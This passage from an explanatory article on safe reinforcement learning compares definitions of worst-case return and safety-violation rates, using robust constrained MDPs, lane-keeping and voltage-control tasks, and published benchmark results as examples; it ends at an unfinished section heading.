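# Measuring worst-case return and safety violations in safe reinforcement learning

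## The two control tasks and the quantities measured

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program runs a task many times, usually in simulation, collects a numerical reward at each step, and adjusts the controller to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the controller must respect while it collects reward, such as the edge of a lane or the highest voltage that equipment can tolerate.

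Papers on safe reinforcement learning report worst-case return (sometimes called "worst-case reward"), which describes how badly a controller can do at its task, and violation rate, which describes how often it breaks a safety limit. Each term covers several quantities, and changing the definition can change which of two controllers ranks higher.

### States, actions and returns

The *state* is the list of quantities that describe the situation at one moment. For a car with automatic steering, these are its distance from the lane centre, its heading and its speed. The *action* is the controller's output, here a steering angle. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the controller's observations to an action. After each action, the simulation advances by one time step and produces a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. An *episode* is one complete run,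 from reset to end, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards.

The mathematical form of this is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, builds it from five items: the states, the actions, the rewards, the distribution of the starting state, and the transition probabilities. The transition probabilities contain the physics. For each state and action they give the chance of every possible next state, and "Markov" means that nothing earlier than the current state and action affects those chances. Because chance enters, the same policy earns different returns in different episodes, so the usual objective is the expected return:

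R(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ]

Here π is the policy, r₁ to rₙ are the rewards at the n steps of an episode, and E is the average over all possible episodes. Theorists often use the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … instead, where the discount factor γ is below 1 so that the total stays finite when a task never ends. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

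### Lane keeping and voltage control

Both example tasks come from Amiri's preprint *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (March 2026), which has not gone through peer review. Amiri proposes a training method called RADAR and reports gains over other methods on both tasks.

In the lane task, a car drives along a straight highway for ten seconds. The vehicle model derives from CARLA, a driving simulator. The policy receives the lateral offset from the lane centre, the heading error and the forward speed, and outputs a steering angle.

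In the voltage task, Amiri uses a standard small power grid, the IEEE 14-bus system, simulated in Grid2Op. A *bus* is a point where lines, generators and consumers connect and where the voltage has a single value. Engineers express that voltage in *per unit* (pu), the actual voltage divided by the nominal one, so 1.05 pu means 5% above nominal, whatever the bus's nominal voltage. The policy sets target voltages for the generators every five minutes through one simulated day. According to the University of Washington's *14 Bus Power Flow Test Case* (1999), the grid represents part of the American Electric Power system in the Midwest as of February 1962 and has "an overabundance of voltage control capability" by the standards of the 1990s. This presumably makes its voltages easier to keep within limits.

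Each task has a reward and a *cost*, a non-negative number for each step where the system breaks a safety limit. Each task's *cost budget*, d, is the limit on the total cost of an episode. Each task also has an *adversary*, an algorithm that interferes with the controller within fixed bounds.

| | Lane keeping | Voltage control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episode | 200 steps of 0.05 s | 288 steps of 5 minutes |
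| Action | steering angle, −0.5 to 0.5 rad | six voltage setpoints, 0.95 to 1.05 pu |
| Reward per step | minus the squared lateral offset | minus the squared voltage deviation from nominal |
| Cost per step | 1 if the lateral offset exceeds 1.5 m | 1 for each bus outside 0.94 to 1.06 pu |
| Largest possible cost | 200 | 4,032 |
| Cost budget d | 10 | 50 |
| Adversary | adds up to 0.1 rad to the steering, either way | shifts each voltage reading by up to 0.05 pu, either way |

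Neither reward can be positive, so the return in both tasks is at most 0. The lane budget of 10 allows half a second outside the 1.5 m limit in a ten-second drive. The voltage budget of 50 allows a single bus to be out of range for four hours and ten minutes, but if all fourteen buses are out of range at once, they use 42 of it in a quarter of an hour.

Amiri's description of the grid doesn't match the standard case. Amiri gives the grid six generators and the policy 18 input variables, which cover the voltages at all buses, the generator outputs and the load demands. The standard case has 14 buses, 5 generators and 11 loads, according to *IEEE 14-Bus System*, a page from ICSEG, a smart-grid research centre in Illinois, so one number for each would make 30 inputs. Amiri may have used a modified grid or a shortened list of inputs, and anyone who rebuilds the task from the text has to guess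 which.

### A limit on expected cost

Expected return alone is not enough to judge whether a controller is acceptable, because good steps can make up for bad ones in the sum. In the lane task, a car that stays 0.5 m off centre throughout earns −50 and incurs no safety cost. A car that holds the exact centre except for 12 steps at 2 m earns a higher return, −48, but exceeds its safety budget.

An obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the car crosses the limit. With a penalty of 1 per step, the second car drops to −60 and loses, as it should. With a penalty of 0.1, it drops only to −49.2 and still wins. The ranking switches at a penalty of about 0.17, but this threshold depends entirely on which two cars are compared. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei object to putting safety into the reward mainly because a designer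 cannot check, before training, which penalty corresponds to the safety requirement. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may stop the controller from learning anything. They also point out that a fixed penalty does nothing about safety during training, even if the finished policy turns out well.

Their proposal is to keep the two apart and to standardise on the *constrained Markov decision process*, an older formalism that has a separate cost function and a threshold that people choose:

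maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

C(π) is the expected total cost, E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ], defined in the same way as the expected return. The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most the threshold d. A task with several safety limits can have several cost functions, each with its own threshold. Because C(π) is an average over episodes, a policy that satisfies the constraint can still have a total cost above d in some episodes.

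A budget is a fairly lenient way to express a safety limit. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish cumulative constraints, which cap a sum or an average over time, from instantaneous ones, which must hold at every step. They write that most limits in a power system are instantaneous, but that a cumulative constraint makes sense for certain voltage or line limits that operators may allow to be breached temporarily. Amiri describes the constraints in both tasks as hard, but they are cumulative by Su and colleagues' definition because a budget of 10 or 50 tolerates some breaches.

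Amiri is also ambiguous about how the cost adds up. The formula for the expected cost discounts each step by a factor of 0.99, but the accompanying text explains the lane budget as more than 10 lane-departure steps out of 200, which is a plain count. If the car spends ten steps outside the limit, the discounted cost is 9.6, nearly the whole budget, when those are the first ten steps, but 1.4 when they are the last ten. The plain count is 10 in both cases, and only the plain count matches Amiri's explanation of the budget.

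### Sensor, actuator and model disturbances

Everything so far describes *nominal performance*, a policy's performance when nothing interferes with it. But real sensors drift, and real steering does not always deliver the commanded angle. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than sixty tasks, classifies these disturbances by where they enter the control loop.

- A *sensor disturbance* changes what the policy observes and leaves the true state as it was.
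- An *actuator disturbance* changes the action after the policy has chosen it and before the system carries it out.
- A *model disturbance* changes the system itself, so that the same action in the same state has different consequences. A heavier vehicle or a stronger wind does this.

Any of these can be random noise or an adversary's choice, and can change at every step or only between episodes.

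Amiri's voltage adversary falsifies sensor readings. A bus at 1.10 pu, far above the limit, can show a reading of 1.05, which looks normal. The cost still accrues because it depends on the true voltage. A false reading can also lead the policy to "correct" a healthy bus and push it out of range.

The adversary in the lane task acts on the steering. When the policy commands straight ahead, the wheels may turn by 0.1 rad, or 5.7 degrees. The policy still observes the true offset and heading, and it can cancel the disturbance with a fifth of its steering range. It must correct the drift quickly, however, because at 20 metres per second a heading error of only 0.05 rad moves the car sideways at one metre per second. At that rate, a car that starts in the centre reaches the 1.5 m limit after 30 steps. Amiri classes the steering attack under "dynamics perturbations", a category that also includes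 changes to the environment. Neither task includes a model disturbance in Gu and colleagues' narrower sense, such as a change in the car's mass.

The *disturbance set* is the collection of disturbances the adversary may choose from, and a worst case is defined only for a stated set. Amiri gives two different sets for the voltage task. The task description allows each reading to move by 0.05 pu, so all fourteen voltage readings can be wrong by that amount at once. The list of training settings instead limits the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, to 0.05. An adversary that shifts all fourteen readings equally can then move each by only about 0.013. The first set is larger, so its worst case can be much worse.

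### The robust version

A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the expected return with its lowest value over the disturbance set. Write δ for a disturbance, Δ for the set, and R(π, δ) for the expected return of policy π under that disturbance:

maximise over π the minimum over δ in Δ of R(π, δ)

The formula defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected return under the disturbance that hurts it most. Grand-Clément develops the theory for model disturbances, where Δ is a set of plausible transition probabilities, for example all those compatible with a limited amount of data. He treats the formula as a game in which the designer first picks a policy and an opponent then picks the transition probabilities. If the policy is already fixed, only the inner minimum remains, which is the policy's worst-case return. Grand-Clément proves that even this problem can be NP-hard for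 general disturbance sets, which means that no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time.

In one of his examples, the policy chooses between two actions each time it visits a starting state. One action leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and the system then returns to the start. The disturbance set has two members, one in which the first action leads to the good state and one in which the second does. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing correctly would give a discounted return of 4.74.

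The worst-case return over the set is 0 for a policy that always picks the first action and 2.37 for one that tosses a coin at every visit. A policy with memory, which tosses a coin once, observes the result, and then repeats or switches its action accordingly, guarantees 4.29 if the opponent fixes the transition probabilities for the whole episode. If the opponent can change them at every visit in response to past events, this policy guarantees only 0.45, because its choices after the first visit are predictable. Amiri's adversary is adaptive in this way and picks a new disturbance at each step.

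Safety limits and disturbances come together in the robust constrained problem. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, require every constraint to hold in its own worst case. Amiri sets the same kind of problem, which in terms of cost reads:

maximise over π the minimum over δ in Δ of R(π, δ), subject to: the maximum over δ in Δ of C(π, δ) is at most d

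The searches for minimum return and maximum cost are separate and can end at different disturbances. For example, a disturbance that holds the car 1.4 m off centre for a whole episode might reduce the return to −392 but leave the cost at zero. Another that pushes the car out to 1.6 m for 20 steps and otherwise leaves it in the centre might reduce the return only to −51 but raise the cost to twice the budget. An adversary that only minimises return would select the first disturbance and miss the violation.

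Combining a constraint with uncertain transition probabilities also weakens a common training technique. Many methods penalize cost with a weight, the Lagrange multiplier, and adjust that weight during training until the policy keeps cost within its limit. In the ordinary constrained problem, under mild conditions, the best value of the penalized problem equals the best value of the constrained one when the weight is right. Ma and colleagues construct a two-state example in which this equality fails once the transition probabilities are uncertain. They note that a penalty method may still find the best policy in particular cases. Amiri trains with a Lagrange multiplier and claims lower violation rates in tests, but no worst-case guarantee.

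## What "worst-case return" can mean

Amiri defines worst-case return as the lowest expected return over all permitted adversaries, which is the inner minimum of the robust problem. The figures reported under that name in the results are instead the lowest return among 100 test episodes against one trained adversary, averaged over five training runs. The term has other uses too, and they can give different results even in an invented example with two policies and two disturbances.

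| | Policy P | Policy Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disturbance A | 200 | 180 |
| Disturbance B | 100 with probability 0.9, 0 with probability 0.1 | 85 |

"Worst-case return" can refer to five quantities. The last two columns of the table below apply them to the example. For the tail return and the lowest test return, every episode runs under disturbance B.

| Quantity | Where chance enters | Minimum over | P | Q |
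| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst expected return | in each episode, but the expectation averages it out | the disturbance set | 90 | 85 |
| Lowest possible return | nowhere, because the minimum covers every chance outcome | disturbances and everything that can happen under them | 0 | 85 |
| Tail return (average of the worst tenth) | in the disturbance and in the episode, with fixed probabilities | no minimum; an average over the low end of the distribution | 0 | 85 |
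| Lowest test return (ten episodes) | in the sample of episodes, so a repeat can give another answer | the episodes in the test | 0 or 100 | 85 |
| Worst training run | in the random seed of each training | the policies that one method produced | needs several runs | needs several runs |

### The worst disturbance and the worst luck

P has the higher worst expected return. Its expected return under B is 0.9 × 100 = 90, and Q's is 85. The adversary controls only the choice between A and B, so P's collapse in one episode in ten lowers its expected return by only 10 points.

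This definition became standard through two operations research papers, *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002, a technical report later published in a journal as Iyengar, 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005). Both papers address the problem that small errors in transition probabilities estimated from data can ruin the resulting policy. Satia and Lave had already worked with sets of transition probabilities in 1973, but according to Iyengar they did not discuss how to construct such a set.

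Iyengar attaches to each state s and action a a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions for the next state s′. The best achievable worst-case value V then follows from a recursion that starts at the last step and works backwards:

V(s) = max over a of { min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of E_p[ r(s, a, s′) + V(s′) ] }

At each state, the recursion evaluates every action under the least favourable distribution in that action's set and keeps the action with the best result. The extra computation is moderate. In Iyengar's tests with 500 states, the robust calculation took between 8 and 9 seconds and the ordinary one just under 5. With 2,000 states, the robust calculation took nearly five times as long.

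*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of minimum for false observations. It defines worst-case value as the return a policy earns under the optimal attacker, who may shift each observation by a limited amount. When the paper compares methods, however, "worst-case reward" means the return under the strongest attack algorithm tried, which an optimal attacker could push lower.

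The lowest possible return is the return when every random outcome is the worst one, however unlikely. P can earn 0 and Q always earns at least 85, so Q ranks well above P on this measure, and would even if P's failure had a probability of one in a million. *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) introduced this minimax criterion to reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example of Heger's in which two policies have expected returns of 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ, and lowest possible returns of 44 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ. The first policy's expected return is 1 higher, but its lowest possible return is 266 lower.

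Heger's learning rule shows how the criterion works in practice. For each state and action the program stores an estimate Q̂, and after every step it sets

Q̂(s, a) ← min{ Q̂(s, a), r + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) }

The estimate can only fall. A single bad outcome lowers it permanently, however many good outcomes follow.

Liang and colleagues explain that the two minima call for different methods because an attacker can study a policy and adapt to it, while the environment's randomness does not depend on the policy.

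The *Greedy Worst-Case Reward* matches neither definition. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed it for tasks with a small set of actions, such as Atari games. At each step, the program calculates which actions a small error in the observation could make the policy choose, takes the one the policy rates lowest, and adds its reward to the total. This is fast because it needs only one pass through an episode. But the result can be higher than the true minimum, because taking the lowest-rated action at each step need not lead to the lowest total. It can also be lower, because the calculation may include actions that no permitted error would produce.

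### Tails, test episodes and training runs

Calculating a tail return requires assigning a probability to each disturbance. If every episode runs under B, the worst tenth of P's episodes are exactly those that return 0, so Q has the higher tail return, 85 to 0. If half the episodes run under A instead, P fails in only 5% of all episodes, and the average of its worst tenth rises to 50, which is still lower than Q's.

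A quantile of the same returns can give the opposite ranking. The 10% quantile is the return that a policy falls below in at most a tenth of episodes. In the half-and-half mixture it is 100 for P and 85 for Q, so P ranks higher. The quantile does not measure how bad the episodes below it are. Heger proposed a criterion of this type, also in 1994, which ignores low returns whose probability is below a chosen level α. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021), short for "Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic", applies "worst-case" to the tail of a distribution of costs, which a later section covers.

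The lowest test return depends on luck. In ten episodes under B, P fails at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Two laboratories can therefore run the same test on the same two policies and publish opposite rankings, one reporting a minimum of 0 for P and the other a minimum of 100. More episodes make a low minimum more likely, so minima from tests with different numbers of episodes are not comparable.

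The lowest of 100 test returns, which Amiri calls a practical lower bound on the true worst case, can be either above or below it. P's worst expected return is 90. If the trained adversary finds only disturbance A, P's minimum is 200. If the adversary finds B, P's minimum over 100 episodes is almost certainly 0.

The worst training run measures the training method rather than a single policy. Training starts from random network weights and explores at random, so two runs of the same program can produce policies of very different quality. Suppose five runs of one method yield policies with expected returns of 95, 95, 95, 95 and 20, and five runs of another all yield 78. The first method has the higher average (80 versus 78) but a much lower worst run (20 versus 78). Amiri reports the mean and standard deviation of five runs, so a failed run would appear only as a wider spread. The worst run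 matters to someone who can train only once, but an engineer who can train five times, test the results and discard the failures may care more about the best run.

### How the disturbance set fixes the result

Adding a disturbance to the set can lower a worst expected return but never raise it, so the number has no meaning until the paper states the set. How fast it falls depends on the policy. Suppose that the 10% failure probability under B is itself uncertain, and that the adversary may change it. A common limit on such changes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution p departs from a reference distribution q:

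D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

It is 0 when the two are equal. The adversary may choose any p whose divergence is at most a stated radius. Q earns 85 under B whatever happens, so only P's value moves:

| Radius of the KL set | Highest failure probability | P's worst expected return | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 90 | P |
| 0.012 | 15% | 85 | tie |
| 0.044 | 20% | 80 | Q |
| 0.51 | 50% | 50 | Q |
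| 2.30 | 100% | 0 | Q |

At a radius of 2.30, the worst expected return equals the lowest possible return. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) shows more generally that once the radius reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest transition probability in the reference model, the adversary can make the worst next state certain at every step. Here p is 0.1, so the threshold is log 10, or 2.30. "Worst expected return over a KL set" can therefore mean anything from the ordinary expected return to the lowest possible return, depending on the radius.

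The size of the push also matters in the lane task. Suppose a steering rule corrects the heading and also commands 0.1 rad of correction for each metre off centre. Under a constant push of 0.1 rad, the car settles 1 m off centre, where the correction cancels the push, and loses 1 unit of reward per step. It loses 0.25 per step under a push of 0.05 rad, and 2.25 under a push of 0.15 rad, which holds it exactly at the 1.5 m safety limit. An adversary that times its pushes could do more damage within the same bounds.

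The choice of norm does not affect the steering disturbance, which is a single number, but it matters a great deal for the fourteen voltage readings. Amiri plots worst-case return for these against the L2 limit rather than the looser limit on each reading. Researchers often choose a norm for convenience. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, a 2025 paper on market impact, says that norm-based sets of transition probabilities are popular because a formula gives their worst member directly. Iyengar advises against sets based on the L2 and L∞ norms because they have no basis in statistical theory, which leaves no principled way to choose their size.

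The worst-case return also depends on what information the adversary has. The coin-tossing policy in Grand-Clément's example guarantees a return of 2.37 only because the adversary must set the transition probabilities before the coin lands. An adversary who saw the chosen action first could send the agent to the bad state every time, and the guarantee would drop to 0. Iyengar's formulation gives the adversary this advantage by letting it pick the distribution separately for each action, so randomising does not improve the policy's guarantee. Amiri's adversary observes the true state and has access to the policy's parameters.

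Finding the best attack on a fixed policy that reacts only to its current observation is itself a Markov decision process, as Liang and colleagues explain. An attacker who observes the full state therefore does not need to remember earlier steps to choose well. It needs only the current state and, if the episode has a fixed length, the number of remaining steps.

Amiri's policies are memoryless, but the adversary is a recurrent network, which has memory. In one test, Amiri varied the number of steps over which the disturbances stay correlated. At one step, all methods performed about equally. At 50 steps, policies from ordinary per-step adversarial training had 63% more safety violations. If the adversary observed the full state, correlation should not lower the true minimum for memoryless policies, so the difference suggests that the one-step adversary was weaker than it could have been.

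Worst-case return also depends on whether the disturbance can change during an episode. Nilim and El Ghaoui write in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that fixed transition probabilities suit data from a stable system, but that the resulting problem seems hard to solve. They therefore solve the changing version, whose worst case is at least as bad. Iyengar proves that the two versions give the same value for a policy that always applies the same rule, provided that the task never ends and rewards are discounted. The proof doesn't cover a plain sum of rewards over a 200-step drive, which ends and has no discounting.

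If disturbances can change between steps, the calculated worst case may also be one that no real system could produce. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The probability of red is one third whatever the proportion, but an adversary that may assume one proportion for the announcement and another for the reveal can lower the calculated probability to one ninth. The recursion above requires that the adversary's choice at one step place no limit on its choices at later steps, a condition Iyengar calls *rectangularity*.

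Amiri's physical limits leave the same freedom. They cap the error in each voltage reading but allow a reading to be 0.05 pu too high at one step and 0.05 pu too low at the next. A coordinated attacker might cause such a jump, but a slowly drifting sensor would not.

### Timid controllers and the replies

The main objection to worst-case return is that the minimum over a large set favours controllers that attempt very little. The example shows this if we add a policy R that earns 20 under every disturbance, and a disturbance C under which P earns 10 and Q earns 12. With only A and B in the set, the ranking by worst expected return is P, Q, R. Adding C reverses the ranking, although R earns only a tenth of what P earns under A. If C never occurs in practice, a user who chooses R gives up most of the return without any benefit.

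*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, by Mihatsch and Neuneier, calls the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive". García and Fernández make the same criticism of using the lowest possible return as the criterion, and cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett. He tested Heger's learning rule on a simulated cliff with random disturbances and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. The controller never reached the goal. Gaskett's alternative rule values the next state by a weighted average of the values of its best and worst actions. With equal weights, it was still about as pessimistic, but it reached the goal in some cases.

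The evidence on worst expected return is less negative. Iyengar generated random problems in which a controller must decide when to stop a process, and used simulated data to build disturbance sets with 95% confidence. The robust policies lost about 15% of nominal performance, but their worst-case value was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policies. He attributes this to the two kinds of policy differing in only a few critical states. He calls the experiments preliminary, and the sets were small because the data for 100 states came from a simulated history of a million steps. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the large sets that worry critics.

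One reply is to let the data determine the size of the set. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that separate intervals for each transition probability can describe statistical error badly and lead to very conservative policies. They recommend sets based on likelihood or KL divergence instead. In Iyengar's version, the radius for 95% confidence is inversely proportional to the number of observations, n, and is about 1.92/n for two outcomes. If P failed in 10% of n trial drives under B, the cautious policy Q has the higher worst-case expected return until n reaches about 157, after which the bolder policy P does. With 1,000 drives, P's worst-case expected return is about 88.

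Data of this kind can't include an attack that nobody has carried out yet, so the limits have to come from knowledge of the system. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* builds elliptical sets to represent how a trader's own orders move the market. Ma and colleagues cite work by Mannor and others on coupled sets, in which the disturbance in one state limits what can happen in another. Such coupling would rule out the impossible urn.

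Another reply is to keep the large set but rely less on the minimum. Ma and colleagues trace objectives that blend nominal and worst-case return back to 2006. If A is the nominal condition and the set contains A, B and C, an equal blend gives P a score of 105, Q 96 and R 20. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead maximises nominal return at each training update without letting worst-case return fall below its previous level. Starting from Q, whose worst case is 12, this rule rejects P, whose worst case is 10. It permits R but doesn't favour it, because R's nominal return is only 20.

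Tail averages are less extreme than the minimum because they weight bad episodes by their probability. They are closely related to worst expected return, since the average of the worst tenth equals the lowest expected return that an adversary could cause by making any episodes up to ten times as likely as they are. For the worst fifth, the factor is five, which raises P's failure probability under B from 10% to 50% and gives an average of 50. P overtakes Q only when the average covers more than the worst two thirds of episodes. Tail averages require known or estimated probabilities. Engineers can estimate these for weather, wear and sensor noise from past records, but a deliberate attacker can change tactics in response to the controller, which makes past frequencies a poor guide to the next attack.

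## What counts as a safety violation

"Violation rate" is as ambiguous as "worst-case return" because a violation can be one time step outside the limit, an episode with at least one such step, or an episode whose total cost exceeds the budget. These counts don't measure a violation's size or duration, so some papers report those too.

### Seven measures and two policies

The total cost of one episode is C = c₁ + … + cₙ, where cₜ is the cost at step t. The indicator uₜ is 1 if cₜ is above 0 and 0 otherwise. E, n and d keep their earlier meanings, and Pr denotes probability.

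Two hypothetical policies for the lane task show how the measures differ. Policy A crosses the 1.5 m limit once in every episode and stays outside for 10 consecutive steps, or half a second. Policy B stays within the limit in nine episodes out of ten, and in the tenth it crosses once and stays outside for 100 consecutive steps, or five seconds. The budget is 10.

| Measure | Formula | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
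| Unsafe-step rate | E[u₁ + … + uₙ] / E[n] | 5% | 5% |
| Mean total cost | E[C] | 10 | 10 |
| Any-violation rate | Pr(C > 0) | 100% | 10% |
| Over-budget rate | Pr(C > d) | 0% | 10% |
| Mean excess | E[max(0, C − d)] | 0 | 9 |
| Longest unsafe stretch | longest run of steps with uₜ = 1, in any episode | 10 steps | 100 steps |
| Largest single-step cost | largest cₜ in any episode | 1 | 1 |

Both policies satisfy the constraint E[C] ≤ d exactly, and the first two measures don't distinguish them. B's any-violation rate is a tenth of A's, but A does better on the over-budget rate, the mean excess and the longest stretch. Two papers could report a "violation rate" for these policies and disagree about which is safer.

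The over-budget rate can also jump when the budget changes slightly. If d drops from 10 to 9, A's rate goes from 0% to 100%, while B's stays at 10%.

When episodes differ in length, the unsafe-step rate depends on whether you pool the steps or average the episodes' rates. Suppose one drive lasts the full 200 steps without a violation and another crashes after 20 steps, 10 of them unsafe. Pooling the steps, as in the formula above, gives 10 out of 220, or 4.5%. Averaging the two drives' rates, 0% and 50%, gives 25%.

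The largest single-step cost is the same for A and B because the lane cost is either 0 or 1. It is more informative in the voltage task, where the cost counts the buses out of range. One step with all fourteen buses out of range has the same total cost, 14, as fourteen steps with one bus out of range. The largest single-step cost is 14 in the first case and 1 in the second, while the unsafe-step rates are 0.3% and 4.9%.

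### How benchmarks settled on mean cost

Before 2019, the field had no agreed way to compare methods on safety. Ray and colleagues report that some researchers compared learning curves by eye and preferred methods whose expected cost had fewer or smaller spikes above the limit, while others counted how often the agent entered an undesired state during training.

Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks released in 2019, comes with a protocol that tracks the mean return, the mean total cost per episode, and the *cost rate*, which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. In the benchmark tasks, the cost at each step is 0 or 1, however many hazards the robot touches at once, so the cost rate is the fraction of training steps that were unsafe.

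They call the choice of cost rate "potentially controversial" and defend it. A lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened. The rate also allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths, although a much longer run can average away a bad start. If the cost rate times the average episode length is at most the budget d, the average training episode satisfied the constraint. In the lane task, this means a cost rate of at most 0.05.

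Ray and colleagues also considered measures that count only the cost above the budget, but rejected them because equal sums of cost "typically" carry equal risk. Policies A and B have the same total cost, but they are equally risky only if each unsafe step adds the same amount of harm regardless of the steps before it. Ray and colleagues also concede that a training run with fluctuating cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one, although the steady one is clearly preferable.

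For ranking, they treat every policy that exceeds the budget on average as worse than every policy that stays within it. Between two policies that stay within it after equally long training, one dominates if it has a better return or cost rate and is no worse on the other. To compare methods across tasks, they divide each method's violation by that of PPO, a standard training method that ignores cost here:

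normalised violation = max(0, E[C] − d) / max(0, E[C of PPO] − d)

A tiny constant keeps the denominator above zero. Across 18 tasks with three training runs each, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which tries to enforce the constraint at every update, kept 78% of PPO's return but also 59% of its violation. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty on cost to PPO, kept 24% of the return and less than 3% of the violation. PPO-Lagrangian ranks higher under their rule because it approximately satisfies the constraint and CPO does not.

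The formula averages over episodes before it subtracts the budget, so Policy B has a normalised violation of 0 even though its mean excess is 9. Subtracting the budget in each episode first never gives a smaller result, and it gives a larger one whenever some episodes fall below the budget and others exceed it.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit on expected cumulative cost as the most widely adopted approach in safe reinforcement learning. In its benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks, a policy counts as safe if its mean total cost over 128 evaluation episodes is below 25.

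The "Safe%" column in their summary of results gives the percentage of tasks on which a method passes this test, averaged over the difficulty levels. PPO-Lagrangian's 96% means that it passed on nearly every task, not that 96% of episodes were within budget.

The test also doesn't measure how close a policy's mean cost is to the budget. PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian use the same kind of penalty with different learning algorithms. On two CRAX tasks, PPO-Lagrangian used most of the budget of 25, while SAC-Lagrangian settled at mean costs of 5.4 and 0.4. Both methods count as safe on the benchmark, although a mean cost near the budget leaves less room for high-cost episodes.

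### How often and by how much

Mean cost and violation rate can rank trained policies in opposite orders. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for trained policies that control a simulated swimming robot. One policy had a mean cost of 21.3 and a violation rate of 38%. Another had a higher mean cost (22.4) but a lower violation rate (28%).

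Their own method changes how the penalty on cost adapts during training. It estimates disturbances in the cost signal and cancels them, a technique from control engineering called active disturbance rejection control. On a simulated racing-car task with PPO, it lowered the violation rate during training by 35%, the mean cost by 39% and the average size of the violations by 55%, compared with an earlier rule for adjusting the penalty. Any of these could be reported as the improvement in safety. The abstract gives reductions of up to 74%, 67% and 89% respectively, which match the best setting in a separate sensitivity test on the same task.

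In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) explain how such disagreements arise. They study policies that adapt to a new task without further training. A neural network of the type used in language models receives the history of its own actions, rewards and costs, and chooses better actions as the history grows. The paper compares an existing method, Safe AD, with a new variant, A-Lag, which makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. This correction strengthens after an episode that exceeds the budget and weakens after one that stays below it.

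Two of their tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah, involve simulated running robots that incur cost above a hidden speed limit. Each test lasts ten episodes, with a budget drawn at random between 0 and 15. Their "violation rate" is the over-budget rate as defined above, and they also report the mean excess. The two are related by

E[max(0, C − d)] = Pr(C > d) × E[C − d, given that C > d]

The last factor is the average overshoot of the episodes that exceed the budget. For policy B it is 90, and 0.1 × 90 gives the mean excess of 9. The results on the two running tasks were:

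| Task and method | Over-budget rate | Average overshoot | Mean excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, Safe AD | 35.6% | about 6 | about 2.2 |
| Ant, A-Lag | 18.4% | about 12 | about 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 12.3% | about 20 | about 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 15.8% | about 13 | about 2.0 |

On Ant, A-Lag exceeded the budget half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much each time, so the two had the same mean excess. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag exceeded the budget more often than Safe AD, but by less each time.

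On Ant, switching on the adjustable correction lowered A-Lag's over-budget rate from 21.0% to 18.4% but raised its mean excess from 1.56 to 2.23, so the average overshoot when over budget grew from about 7 to about 12. One possible reason is that the method predicts only the cost of the next step, so it can't account for costs that build up later.

A policy can have a lower mean cost than another and still exceed its budget more often, as A-Lag did on HalfCheetah. The random budgets make such cases more likely. For example, if the budget is 4 or 12 with equal probability, a policy that costs exactly 6 in every episode has a mean cost below the average budget of 8 but exceeds its budget half the time.

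The experiments used only three training runs per method, so small differences in these rates may not persist with more runs. The gap on Ant is large, but A-Lag's return in the last three episodes was 18% lower. In the five tasks that Kwon and colleagues tested, A-Lag never had both a lower over-budget rate and a higher final return.

A third method shows why a violation rate should be reported alongside the return. In a maze with a hidden goal, it had the lowest over-budget rate of the three methods (10.8%) but almost never found the goal.

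### Unbroken stretches and peaks

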